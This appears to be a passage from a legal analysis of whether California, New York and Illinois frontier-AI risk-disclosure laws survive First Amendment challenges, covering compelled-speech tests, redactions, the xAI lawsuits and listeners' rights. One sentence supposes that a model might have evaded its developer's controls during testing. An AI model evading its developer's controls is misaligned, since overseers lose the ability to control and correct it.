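OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a long report on the model's testing, included work by METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models complete long tasks. SB 53 would require OpenAI to say how far such groups were involved, but not to involve them. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply with a sentence saying so. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the corresponding part of the framework in California and New York as a "self-described policy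 commitment".

The company might object that the sentence makes it look careless. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that undercut a company's own message than of those that tell users how a product works, though they say this is not a formal rule. The sentence about evaluators does some of both. But unlike the conflict-minerals label, it doesn't use a phrase that implies moral blame, and the company can explain next to it why it did the testing itself. The state would probably win on this clause.

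SB 53 also lets developers include all this information in a larger document, such as a system card. A company that already publishes system cards might have to add only a few paragraphs, which makes it hard to argue that the duty is unduly burdensome.

### Redactions

Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must keep the unredacted information for five years.

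This removes much of the objection that xAI raised to AB 2013. It also makes the publication duties look narrower, because the state isn't demanding instructions for a cyberattack or the details of an unpatched weakness. The duty to justify redactions also compels speech, but only mildly, because the developer gives its own reason for its own decision. It might write, for example, that it removed the names of several tests because they would help someone make a pathogen.

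The main uncertainty is what "necessary" means. The section doesn't provide a way to get redactions approved in advance, so a developer can't be sure that the Attorney General will accept its judgement. If he read the word narrowly and demanded disclosure of something valuable, the company could challenge the demand on free-speech grounds and perhaps also as a taking of property. A challenge brought before any such dispute would be much weaker.

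| SB 53 duty | What it requires | Likely test in the Ninth Circuit | State's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework: security, governance, incidents, thresholds and safeguards | Company policy, with some judgement about thresholds | Central Hudson | Fairly strong |
| Framework: models used internally | Company policy on models that may never go on sale | Central Hudson or strict scrutiny | Uncertain |
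| Justification for changing the framework | The company's reason for a past decision | Central Hudson or Zauderer | Fairly strong |
| Basic facts about a released model | Facts | Zauderer | Very strong |
| Risk assessments and their results | Test results, decisions and judgements | Central Hudson or strict scrutiny | Uncertain |
| Outside evaluators and other steps taken | Facts about past events | Zauderer or Central Hudson | Strong |
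| Explanation of redactions | The company's reason for a past decision | Same as for the redacted document | Strong |

The likely tests in the table are predictions, since no court has ruled on any of these clauses. A court that limited *Zauderer* to advertising or to preventing deception would apply a stricter test even to requirements to disclose basic facts.

### The dispute over risk summaries

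The GPT-5 system card shows why the risk summaries are hard to classify. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biological and chemical capability and applied the corresponding safeguards. It called this a precaution and wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. The card therefore reported test results and a decision, along with a judgement about what uncertain evidence meant. OpenAI was free to publish that judgement, but a developer challenging SB 53 would argue that California can't require it.

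The strongest precedent for the developer is *Sanchez*. According to the National Law Review's summary, the majority objected to climate-risk reports because they involve "predictive, subjective, and potentially ideological judgments". An assessment of catastrophic AI risk can be even more speculative. Insurers have long records of floods and storms, but developers have no comparable history of AI catastrophes and have to infer from laboratory tests what a malicious user might do with a model. Two competent teams could easily disagree.

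The subject is also contested, both scientifically and politically. Some researchers think losing control of an advanced AI system is a serious danger, and others think the idea is confused. On 12 November 2026, a coalition of online safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A developer that reports a serious risk may give opponents like these material to use against it, and one that reports no serious risk has taken a side in the dispute. In the glyphosate case, scientific disagreement was enough to rule out *Zauderer*, even without a political fight of this kind.

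Developers can also point out that many potential victims aren't customers. Someone killed by an engineered virus may never have heard of the model that helped a person make it. A report on dangers to the general public is arguably more like a contribution to a policy debate than like product information.

That last argument is weaker than it seems, because states often require product information that protects people other than the buyer. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), the Second Circuit applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps that contained mercury. The labels told buyers to recycle the lamps or dispose of them as hazardous waste, in order to protect public health and the environment, including for people who had never bought a lamp. In *Sanchez*, too, the court accepted cutting emissions as a substantial interest. California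 needs a separate reason to call the risk summaries commercial speech, but once it has one, it can rely on benefits to the public.

The best reason to treat the summaries as commercial speech is their link to a product. Developers must publish a summary about each model when they release it. SB 261, by contrast, required companies to discuss their whole business and how climate change might affect it. Some buyers also have a direct interest in catastrophic risk. A bank that connects a model to its payment system would want to know whether the model had evaded its developer's controls during testing. The link to a product and buyers' interest make the summaries more like the reports Oregon required on specific drugs, which the Ninth Circuit treated as commercial speech even though they included explanations.

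California can also argue that, although SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, it lets developers set their own thresholds, choose their own tests and reach their own conclusions. A developer that thinks its model poses no catastrophic risk can publish that conclusion. It doesn't have to repeat a government warning, unlike sellers of glyphosate, who would have had to.

Developers' freedom to reach their own conclusions answers the complaint that the state is dictating what they say, but it doesn't show that the state may make them speak. SB 261 also left companies free to reach their own conclusions, and it failed anyway. This freedom also makes the reports less useful for comparing models. In SB 53's findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", yet two developers with different thresholds could describe equally dangerous models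 in different terms. Under *Central Hudson*, a challenger could argue that such reports don't directly advance the state's aim.

The companies' earlier publications also help the state's case. The legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", which suggests that the work is manageable and that they expect readers to find it useful. But a company that volunteers information hasn't consented to a law requiring it. A charity that voluntarily publishes its fundraising costs can still object if the state orders it to recite them to every donor. A company that publishes voluntarily can also stop, or leave out a subject it has come to regard as misleading.

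*NetChoice* could help either side, because the Ninth Circuit objected there to assessments of harmful content but not necessarily to reports on other risks. Most of SB 53's risks involve what a model does, such as stealing money or carrying out a cyberattack. Expert-level help with weapons is different because the model may provide it in words, so a developer could argue that the state is making it judge which information is dangerous. That argument isn't frivolous, even though the act's exclusion for publicly available information weakens it and a recipe for nerve gas is very different from the lawful content at issue in *NetChoice*.

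A lot may depend on how the court reads "results". The word could require a developer to report only what tests it ran, how the model did, and whether it crossed the company's own threshold. That is fairly close to a measurement, even though the company had to choose the threshold. The word could also require a forecast of whether the model will contribute to mass deaths, which would be much closer to what SB 261 requires. Federal courts can narrow a state law to avoid a constitutional problem only if its wording readily allows this, as the Supreme Court explained in *Virginia v. American Booksellers* (1988). SB 53's wording seems to allow the narrower reading, because it refers to the results of assessments that the developer conducted under its own framework.

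On that reading, California probably has a slightly better than even chance of persuading the Ninth Circuit that the summaries are commercial speech. The law would then have to pass intermediate scrutiny without studies like those California had for emissions. But in *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), the Supreme Court accepted less formal evidence, including history, consensus and common sense. California could point out that published test results let outside researchers find mistakes and let customers avoid a model they consider unsafe. The state would be wise to rely on these immediate effects as well as on preventing catastrophes, because it can't yet show how often publication prevents a catastrophe.

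### If strict scrutiny applied

If the court decided that the summaries weren't commercial speech, California would need a compelling interest to require them. Nobody would seriously dispute that preventing mass deaths is one, but the state would still have to show that the danger is real. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The Court wanted proof of an actual problem, and the state's studies showed at most a correlation between games and aggression.

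SB 53's findings refer to "concern" that advanced AI systems "could have capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". Those words alone might not satisfy *Brown*. California could also offer test results and developers' own statements as evidence. A company that has applied special safeguards because its model might help people make biological weapons would have some difficulty arguing in court that the danger is imaginary.

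The state could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which upheld a federal ban on supporting terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful advocacy. The Supreme Court accepted the government's prediction that such help would free up resources for violence. But it was deferring to Congress and the executive branch on national security and foreign affairs, and a state legislature may not get the same deference.

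Confidential filing is probably the biggest obstacle for California, because SB 53 already uses it for risk assessments of models that developers use internally. Summaries of those assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, where only staff with a specific need to know may see them. A challenger would ask why the state couldn't collect the assessments of released models in the same way, and have the office warn the public in its own words if it found something alarming. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual report on safety incidents anyway.

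California would answer that confidential reports to officials aren't enough. The act gives the office no power to stop a release, so a confidential report of a serious danger might change nothing. A public report lets thousands of researchers and customers look for errors and put pressure on the developer. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on outsiders noticing a problem and the company responding in time. The legislature could also solve part of the problem by giving the office more power, and a court might consider that a less speech-restrictive alternative.

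The state could also test models itself, although this would work less well than it did for the subscription-page score discussed earlier. An ordinary subscription gives access to a model with its safeguards on. Developers often assess dangerous capabilities by testing versions that don't refuse harmful requests, and officials would need developers' cooperation to do the same.

A challenger could also propose direct regulation, as in *Sanchez*. California tried something similar for AI with SB 1047, which would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model and keep the ability to shut it down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes SB 53 as its pared-down successor. Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible, so California could argue that some forms of direct regulation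 wouldn't work. That argument is more persuasive than citing the governor's opposition.

A court would also ask why the law covers only some dangerous models. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million doesn't have to publish risk summaries, even if its model could do as much harm as a larger rival's. The legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future. But in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), the Supreme Court said that a state doesn't have to address every part of a problem at once, and it upheld a restriction on speech under strict scrutiny, which few restrictions survive. The revenue threshold therefore weakens the state's defense of the law, but a court probably wouldn't strike the law down for that reason alone.

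The risk summaries would probably fail strict scrutiny in the Ninth Circuit. California would have to prove that publishing them prevents harm that filing them confidentially would not, and it has little evidence of that so far. Its best chance is to argue that the summaries are commercial speech.

### Different wording in New York and Illinois

New York's framework duty differs from California's by only a few words. California asks how a developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while the text published by the New York State Senate requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. "Handles" may help the state slightly, because it suggests a description of what the company does rather than its general outlook. "In detail" makes the duty more burdensome, since a developer that covered a subject in two paragraphs for California might need ten pages for New York. It also gives officials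 more room to reject a framework as too vague.

If New York later adds a publication requirement by regulation, a court would have to judge that requirement on its own terms. A requirement to publish a timeline of a safety incident would be easier to defend than one to explain what the company's mistakes meant for the future of AI.

Another difference is that New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, along with a state-backed research consortium. A challenger could argue that the state exempts some dangerous models from oversight because of who made them. The exemption is easier to justify under *Central Hudson* than under strict scrutiny, since university research usually has a weaker connection to sales.

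New York would at least have the advantage of defending its law in the Second Circuit, where *Sorrell* supports applying *Zauderer* to disclosures that protect the public as well as customers. *Sorrell* is less useful for a judgement about catastrophic risk, because it concerned whether lamps contain mercury, which a chemist can determine.

Illinois faces less helpful precedent in the Seventh Circuit. *Entertainment Software Association v. Blagojevich* (2006) struck down a state law requiring shops to put an "18" sticker on video games that met the state's definition of sexually explicit. The court distinguished the mercury labels because deciding whether a game met the definition was much more a matter of opinion. Developers could likewise argue that applying Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk is a matter of opinion. The state would answer that the sticker law made shops display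 a conclusion in the state's terms, while SB 315 lets developers write their own assessments.

The engrossed version of Illinois's SB 315 (the text with its amendments written in) requires risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", according to the Illinois General Assembly. A format requirement is usually a small burden, and the stated purpose helps Illinois argue that it is preventing deception, a justification that even judges with a narrow reading of *Zauderer* accept. But the state would still have to show which claims mislead people. Machine-readable text also doesn't have to be standardised, so two developers could comply with searchable files that are hard to compare.

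The other feature is the published audit report. Whether the developer followed its framework is mostly a factual question, but the auditor's detailed view of the developer's internal controls will involve more judgement. A developer that disagrees with the auditor can respond in its own words, but it still has to publish the criticism.

### The executive order and the lawsuits so far

President Trump signed the executive order on state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It required the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws within 90 days. The list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

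The order's wording doesn't specify which disclosures violate the First Amendment, and it doesn't make every disclosure law unconstitutional. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. The administration was evidently willing to consider some compulsory disclosure, at least if the federal government chose the rules.

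Jacobs reports in *xAI sues Colorado over AI law* that the order singled out Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems for criticism. The order's task force at the Justice Department can challenge state laws, but a developer would be a more natural party to bring a First Amendment claim against SB 53, because its speech is at stake. The federal government has a more direct interest in arguing that a state law conflicts with federal law or burdens interstate commerce.

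As of late November 2026, no developer appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. The most important case for all three is xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling could endanger the three risk laws, and that even an intermediate test would give companies a stronger basis for suing. The second point is right, although this analysis suggests most of SB 53 could pass such a test.

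xAI has also sued Colorado. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) recounts that the company filed the case on 9 April 2026 and objected both to changing its Grok model and to making disclosures about how it mitigates bias. Colorado's definition of discrimination excluded efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. xAI called the required disclosures viewpoint-based, an argument that is harder to make against SB 53, whose definition of catastrophic risk contains no comparable political exception. A ruling against Colorado on that ground would therefore do limited damage to the risk laws.

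The advocacy groups' November lawsuit targets AI companies, not the disclosure laws. New York's act expressly gives private parties no right to sue over violations, but they can still quote a published risk report as evidence in a lawsuit brought on other grounds. This gives developers a reason to write cautiously, and perhaps to challenge the duty to publish.

Timing could affect any such challenge. On 18 November 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked SB 261 during the appeal, about six weeks before the first climate-risk reports were due, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*. A company seeking a preliminary injunction against SB 53 would have to explain why it had waited since January 2026. In New York and Illinois, where the framework duties have not yet begun, challengers could still ask a court to act before they had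 to publish anything.

But developers might gain little from winning in only one state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have effectively created a national standard because developers operate their models across the country. A developer that won an injunction against New York would still have to publish much the same framework for California, so a New York judge might reasonably question how much harm the injunction would prevent.

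## Listeners' rights as a reason to require disclosure

A developer that challenges a disclosure law asserts its own right not to speak. The law's defenders often reply that readers also have First Amendment interests, which accurate information serves. Lawyers call an audience's interest in receiving information and ideas "listeners' rights". The Supreme Court has recognised such rights since the 1960s, mostly in cases where the government interfered with someone who wanted to address an audience. Disclosure laws instead compel companies to speak when they would rather not, and judges and scholars disagree about how far listeners' rights help a state justify doing so.

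### What the Supreme Court has said audiences may claim

*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) concerned a 1962 federal law that required the Post Office to hold unsealed mail from abroad if the Treasury classed it as "communist political propaganda", and to deliver it only if the addressee asked. Corliss Lamont, who published political pamphlets, sued when the Post Office held back his copy of the *Peking Review*. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, officials took the lawsuit as a sign that he wanted such mail and offered to deliver it, but he then objected to being on a list of people who wanted communist propaganda.

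In *Lamont v. Postmaster General*, Justice Douglas wrote for the Court that making people ask for their mail limited the addressees' own First Amendment rights. A schoolteacher without tenure might not dare to return the request card. Justice Brennan added that it was unclear whether propaganda printed for a foreign government had any protection of its own, so it mattered that the addressees were asserting their own rights. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case, this was the first decision to hold that the First Amendment includes a "right to receive".

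In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the audience's interest to uphold an order against a private company. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had told a Pennsylvania radio station to give the journalist Fred Cook free time to reply to an attack it had broadcast on him. MTSU's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* quotes Justice White's statement that the right of viewers and listeners, not that of broadcasters, "is paramount". The Court said listeners were entitled to hear a range of ideas on public questions, but it tied this reasoning to broadcasting licences, because the government had given each station a scarce frequency that it denied to others.

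The U.S. Supreme Court later kept *Red Lion* narrow. In *CBS v. Democratic National Committee* (1973), it refused to give political groups a right to buy airtime. It feared that people who could pay would dominate, and that the FCC would have to decide case by case who should be heard. A year later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, it struck down a Florida law that gave election candidates a right of reply in newspapers, even though many cities had only one paper. In *Moody*, the 2024 social media case, it held that a state may not interfere with private speech to create what it considers a better balance of views.

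*Red Lion* therefore gives little support for requiring disclosure from AI developers, which need no broadcasting licence. LASST, the AI safety law nonprofit that supported California against xAI, stressed how few companies can afford to build the largest models, citing an estimate that the biggest training runs would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. But LASST used these facts to show how little buyers know about what they are buying, which is a sounder argument after *Tornillo*.

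In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), the Supreme Court recognized an audience's First Amendment interest in hearing a speaker in person but still ruled against the audience. American professors had invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist economist, to speak at their universities. Immigration law barred him as an advocate of communism, and the Attorney General refused to waive the bar because Mandel had strayed from the stated purposes of an earlier visit. The government argued that the professors could read his books or listen to him by telephone. The Court rejected that argument because live discussion had value of its own. It nevertheless upheld the refusal because the Attorney General had given a reason that was legitimate on its face, and it would not weigh that reason against the professors' interest.

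*Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976) is the most important of these cases for disclosure. Virginia treated advertising prescription drug prices as unprofessional conduct for a pharmacist. The plaintiffs were a customer who needed prescription drugs every day and two organisations whose members bought them. In Richmond, 40 tablets of the same antibiotic cost $2.59 at one pharmacy and $6.00 at another. The Court held that customers were entitled to receive price information that pharmacists wanted to give them, and thought many people cared more about this information than about the day's politics.

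In *Bellotti* (1978) and *Citizens United* (2010), the Court protected corporate speech largely because of the audience's interest in hearing it. The companies in *Bellotti* wanted to campaign against a proposed income tax, and the Court protected their speech for its value to voters. In a footnote, it added that a state may require advertisements to identify their source so that people can evaluate the arguments.

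Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to offer a critical film about Hillary Clinton through video on demand during the 2008 presidential primaries. The Supreme Court struck down, five to four, the federal ban on corporate spending for such messages, partly because voters are entitled to hear from many sources and judge them for themselves. But it upheld, eight to one, rules that made the group name itself in its advertisements for the film and made large spenders file public reports. Citizens United objected that the spoken disclaimer would take up four seconds of advertisements that might last only ten, but the Court thought the rules helped voters decide how much weight to give the message.

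### From shield to reason

In *Lamont* and *Virginia Pharmacy*, the audience's interest gave listeners grounds to object when the government interfered with a willing speaker. This protection is especially useful where the speaker has few rights or none. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, applies it to chatbots. China published draft rules in 2023 that would have forbidden companies to make negative statements about the nation's leaders. Sunstein argues that a similar American rule for AI would be unconstitutional, largely because of the interests of people who read a chatbot's answers, whether or not the chatbot has any rights. He acknowledges that courts have yet to settle whether the First Amendment protects people who seek to read something from an AI system.

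The listeners' rights argument for disclosure laws starts from the consumer rationale for protecting advertising, which *Virginia Pharmacy* established. On that rationale, a ban on price advertising does serious harm because it keeps information from consumers, while a law that makes a pharmacist post prices gives them more. The pharmacist may dislike it, but his wish to hide his prices was never the reason for protecting his advertisements. Courts can therefore review the duty to post prices more leniently than the ban, which is roughly the result in *Zauderer*. Judge Bernal relied on the same premise in xAI's case, writing that protecting commercial speech furthers the consumer's interest in "the free flow of commercial information", as The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him.

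*Citizens United* supports part of this reasoning, since the Court relied on voters' interest in information both to strike down the ban on independent corporate election spending and to uphold the disclosure rules. But the film's promoters, like Zauderer, had chosen to advertise, whereas a developer must publish a frontier AI framework even if it has never publicly discussed catastrophic risk.

The argument also depends on the information being accurate. Pharmacy prices are easy to check, but if a developer's forecast of a catastrophe is little better than a guess, readers may overestimate how much anyone knows. They would still learn what the developer thinks, which could be worth knowing because the developer also decides whether to release the model.

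### Why listeners cannot simply demand speech

In *Virginia Pharmacy*, the Court wrote that freedom of speech "presupposes a willing speaker". Listeners' First Amendment rights therefore don't require xAI to tell customers what it put into Grok, and customers would need a statute to compel that disclosure.

The public has no general constitutional right to information, even from the government, apart from some access to court proceedings. In *Houchins v. KQED* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a broadcaster's claim to enter a county jail where a prisoner had killed himself. In *McBurney v. Young* (2013), it said that the Constitution does not guarantee a right to the information that freedom-of-information laws provide. It would be strange for the public to have a stronger constitutional claim to a private company's files than to the government's.

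Listeners' rights can still help justify a statute, but a disclosure's usefulness to its audience isn't always enough. Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio and signed some of them only "concerned parents and tax payers". The state fined her $100 for leaving out her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court accepted that readers might find an author's name useful, but held that giving voters more relevant information did not justify making a writer say something she would otherwise omit. The Court had also struck down the disclosure requirement in *Riley*, the fundraisers' case, although a donor would certainly find it useful to know how much of the money reaches the charity. A state can rely much more on listeners' interests once a court has classified the speech as commercial.

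Even in commercial cases, judges worry that if consumer curiosity could justify a disclosure requirement, there would be no limit to what the government could make companies disclose. *International Dairy Foods v. Amestoy* (1996), the milk-label case that Judge Bernal echoed, illustrates the concern. It involved a growth hormone that made cows produce more milk. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the hormone and found no significant difference in the milk, but many Vermonters wanted to know which products came from treated cows. Vermont took no position on whether the hormone was good or bad.

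The Second Circuit blocked the law by two votes to one. The majority did not doubt that shoppers were interested, but reasoned that if interest alone were enough, states could require companies to disclose almost any fact about how they make their products. It noted that shoppers might also want to know what grain the cows ate, which medicines they had received and how old they were at slaughter. The majority was also troubled that the label worked as a warning about a production method that made no discernible difference to the milk.

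Judge Leval, dissenting, thought the majority had misdescribed the state's interest. He considered Vermonters' concerns about human health, the health of cows, the survival of small dairy farms and the use of biotechnology in food to be more than idle curiosity. He argued that the dairy producers were using the First Amendment to conceal information, when its purpose is to help information circulate. He also noted that the ruling applied only where a state offered no reason beyond curiosity. The Second Circuit adopted that limit in 2001 when it upheld Vermont's mercury-labeling law.

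The distinction between curiosity and concern is not very firm, because people are usually curious about a product for some reason. In practice, it requires a legislature to state that reason and perhaps support it. SB 53 does this better than the milk law, since it names the deaths and damage it is meant to prevent. AB 2013 is less explicit, and xAI has called California's interest "mere consumer curiosity". One answer is LASST's examples of business users, which include clinics that are legally required to check how their suppliers treat health information.

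Branum (2025), in *First Amendment Tech Transparency Roadmap*, a guide for legislators from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points to a firmer limit. The Supreme Court has said that neither curiosity nor a general public interest would justify a law that opens editorial decisions to examination. A developer could use that statement against AB 2013 if it persuaded a court that its choices about training data are editorial, but it would have a harder time arguing the same about a test of whether its model gives out nerve-gas recipes.

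**Standing to sue.** In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. They argued, among other things, that the removals stopped them from hearing other people. Justice Barrett, writing for a six-justice majority, called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any user who claimed an interest in somebody's posts sue over their removal. A listener must have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". The professors in *Mandel* had that connection because they had invited Mandel to speak. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* said that open debate online mattered to their work but did not identify a particular removal that had harmed them as listeners.

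A listener who wants a federal court to stop an official from silencing a developer would need more than a general interest in AI risk. A researcher who had arranged to receive a developer's test results, and could show that the official had blocked them, would have a much stronger case than a subscriber who only wants to stay informed. The researcher would also have to show that an injunction would make a difference, since the developer might have kept the results private anyway.

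After *Murthy*, a state can still invoke listeners' interests when it defends a law, because the state is already in court. But the decision leaves listeners dependent on the state to raise them. If an attorney general settles, as California's did with X over content-moderation reports, readers who would have used the reports will rarely have a constitutional claim of their own.

### Scholars who start with the audience, and scholars who start with the speaker

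The philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn gave the audience-centred view its classic form in *Free Speech and Its Relation to Self-Government* (1948). His model was a town meeting, where citizens need to hear the relevant facts and arguments before they vote on what the town should do. He required only that "everything worth saying shall be said", not that everyone speak. The moderator may therefore stop a twentieth person from repeating a point, but may not silence anyone because their view is unwelcome.

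Meiklejohn's theory does not fully support either side in the AI cases. Voters deciding how to regulate dangerous models need to know about them, so his theory gives risk reports considerable value. Yet he thought that a merchant advertising goods had a different constitutional status from a citizen discussing the general welfare. On that view, much product information would fall outside the First Amendment altogether, and a state could compel its disclosure as freely as it regulates other business.

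In *The Constitutional Status of Commercial Speech* (2000), Yale law professor Robert Post distinguishes commercial speech from public discourse, the speech through which people take part in forming public opinion. He argues that participants in public discourse must be free to decide what to say, because otherwise they could not regard the resulting public opinion as partly their own. Commercial speech matters for the information it gives people. In a passage that LASST quotes, Post writes that with commercial disclosures "the autonomy of speakers is not at stake, only the conveyance of information". On this view, requiring fuller information advances constitutional values.

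Helen Norton's *Powerful Speakers and Their Listeners* (2019) puts more weight on inequality between speakers and listeners. Some speakers know much more than their listeners or have power over them, as is often true of employers and workers, or professionals and clients. In those relationships, she argues, courts should focus more on listeners' interests and let the government ban lies or require accurate disclosures. Developers of large AI models seem to fit, since outsiders can't see the training data and may not be able to run the most important tests. The theory would be harder to apply to a two-person firm covered by AB 2013, which may know less about the model it has adapted than its corporate customers do.

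In *The New Lochner* (2016), Amanda Shanor considers what happens if courts forget why commercial speech is protected. She compares recent free-speech victories for business to *Lochner v. New York* (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. Nearly all economic activity involves communication, so a strong right for companies to decide what they say could undo much ordinary regulation. Her argument explains why the definition of commercial speech matters so much in xAI's case, but it is less helpful in deciding where to draw the line, because Meiklejohn's merchant and a newspaper publisher are both in business.

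Martin Redish, a law professor at Northwestern, rejects the view that commercial speech deserves less First Amendment protection. In *The Value of Free Speech* (1982), he argued that free expression ultimately serves individual self-realisation, which includes private choices as well as political ones. He later argued that giving sellers less protection amounts to viewpoint discrimination, since a consumer activist who attacks a product has full protection while the manufacturer who answers may have less. The equivalent objection for AI would be that a nonprofit can call a model dangerous without publishing its evidence, while the developer must publish an assessment of the same danger.

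The objection to treating the developer and the nonprofit differently has some force when both are arguing about AI policy, but less when only the developer has a complete set of test results. The state isn't making the developer answer its critics, and it would presumably gain little by asking the nonprofit for tests it couldn't run. However, the more the state requires opinions instead of results, the less the developer's greater knowledge justifies treating the two differently.

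Eugene Volokh's *The Law of Compelled Speech* (2018) separates laws that only compel speech from laws that also deter or change other speech. The second kind should concern supporters of listeners' rights too. The law in *Tornillo* required a newspaper to print a reply from a candidate it had criticised, so the newspaper could avoid printing one by not criticising the candidate. Readers might then have learned less.

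Risk disclosures could have a similar effect. A developer that must publish the results of its assessments has a reason to run fewer of them, or to avoid the tests most likely to produce alarming findings. Its lawyers may replace frank statements with cautious ones, particularly since SB 53 penalises misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this danger but probably doesn't remove it. Whether the public ends up better informed is partly an empirical question, and there is little experience with the AI laws so far to help answer it.

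Post and Norton better explain the outcomes of *Virginia Pharmacy* and *Zauderer*. The speaker-centred view fits *Riley* and the pregnancy-centre case better, because the Court focused in those cases on what the speakers wanted to say and showed little interest in what the audience would learn. The Supreme Court has never chosen between the two views, so lawyers on either side can accurately cite its decisions.

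### The Knight Institute's brief

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University applied the audience-centred argument to AI developers in a brief filed in xAI's appeal on 22 July 2026. The Institute describes large technology companies as gatekeepers of information about how they build AI systems and how those systems work and affect what people read and hear. It argues that transparency laws can break these "information monopolies" and help people make informed decisions "as both consumers and citizens".

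The Knight Institute's legal claim is more modest than the language about monopolies. The Institute argues for a relaxed standard of review for laws that help accurate information about commercial products or services circulate. Under that standard, it says, xAI has not shown a violation, because AB 2013 serves the state's interest in informing users and does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly. The Institute asked the Ninth Circuit to affirm only on the First Amendment claim, leaving aside xAI's property and vagueness arguments.

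Stephany Kim, a lawyer on the brief, said in the Knight Institute's announcement that AI companies shouldn't also be "deciding what the public gets to know about them". That seems a fair description of a problem, but as a legal principle it would reach well beyond AI, since every company decides what to tell the public unless a law requires more. Knight's argument is narrower because it covers only requirements to disclose accurate and useful information about a commercial product, and only when the burden isn't undue.

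Knight also has to answer xAI's claim that ordinary users can't do much with a list of datasets. Two AI policy organisations and a group of researchers partly answered it in another brief. According to MLex's summary of that brief, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), they argue that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. One of their examples is "benchmark contamination", in which the training data includes questions from a standard test, so a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Few users would spot this themselves, but audiences often learn through intermediaries, and a reviewer could spot it and tell them.

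Knight's phrase "consumers and citizens" covers two audiences that courts may treat separately. Knight's argument is easiest to make when both want the same fact, such as whether a model was trained on personal information. A high-level summary of training data contains many such facts, but a catastrophic-risk report may have several audiences that want different things.

### Who listens to a catastrophic-risk report

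Buyers have the clearest claim, but their claims differ. A company that builds a tutoring service on someone else's model would want to know which dangerous abilities the developer found, because its own users might try to exploit them. It might also need to know whether the developer's safeguards still work after the company adapts the model. Someone who pays for a chatbot to plan holidays has less practical use for the report, but may not want to support a company that takes large risks with other people's lives, much as some Vermont shoppers did not want to support a farming method.

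*Amestoy* can still be distinguished because the growth hormone made no discernible difference to the milk, whereas a dangerous capability is a feature of the model itself, even if most customers never use it. The case would be a closer analogy if a state required a developer to disclose something that had no discernible effect on its product, such as who designed its office.

**Investors** also have an interest in disclosure. In *Sanchez*, the Ninth Circuit accepted that California has a substantial interest in reducing what National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) calls "information asymmetries for investors". A developer whose model contributed to a billion dollars of damage could face enormous lawsuits, and shareholders would want to know if there was a serious chance of that. The court found the connection between a company's value and its suppliers' emissions too remote, but the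 connection here is much closer.

But the investor argument explains only part of SB 53. The act applies whether or not a developer has outside shareholders, and large investors in a private company can often demand information before investing. Investors may also care less about deaths than about liability. If a developer would not have to pay for a disaster it caused, the danger might hardly affect the value of its shares, although it would matter a great deal to everyone else.

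Bystanders have the most at stake but the weakest connection to a sale. Norton's theory covers them fairly well, since they know little and cannot protect themselves by choosing another product. The consumer rationale from *Virginia Pharmacy* does not cover them, because they are not making a purchase that the information could inform.

American law requires some disclosures that serve people who are not the discloser's customers. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Congress passed a law in 1986 that makes many industrial plants report the toxic chemicals they release. The federal government publishes the figures, so neighbours who buy nothing from a local factory can still look up its releases. In *Environmental Defense Center v. EPA* (2003), the Ninth Circuit upheld a federal rule that made operators of storm drains tell the public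 about the dangers of dumping waste. LASST cites that decision as an application of *Zauderer*, and this reading suggests that the audience for a required disclosure may extend beyond customers.

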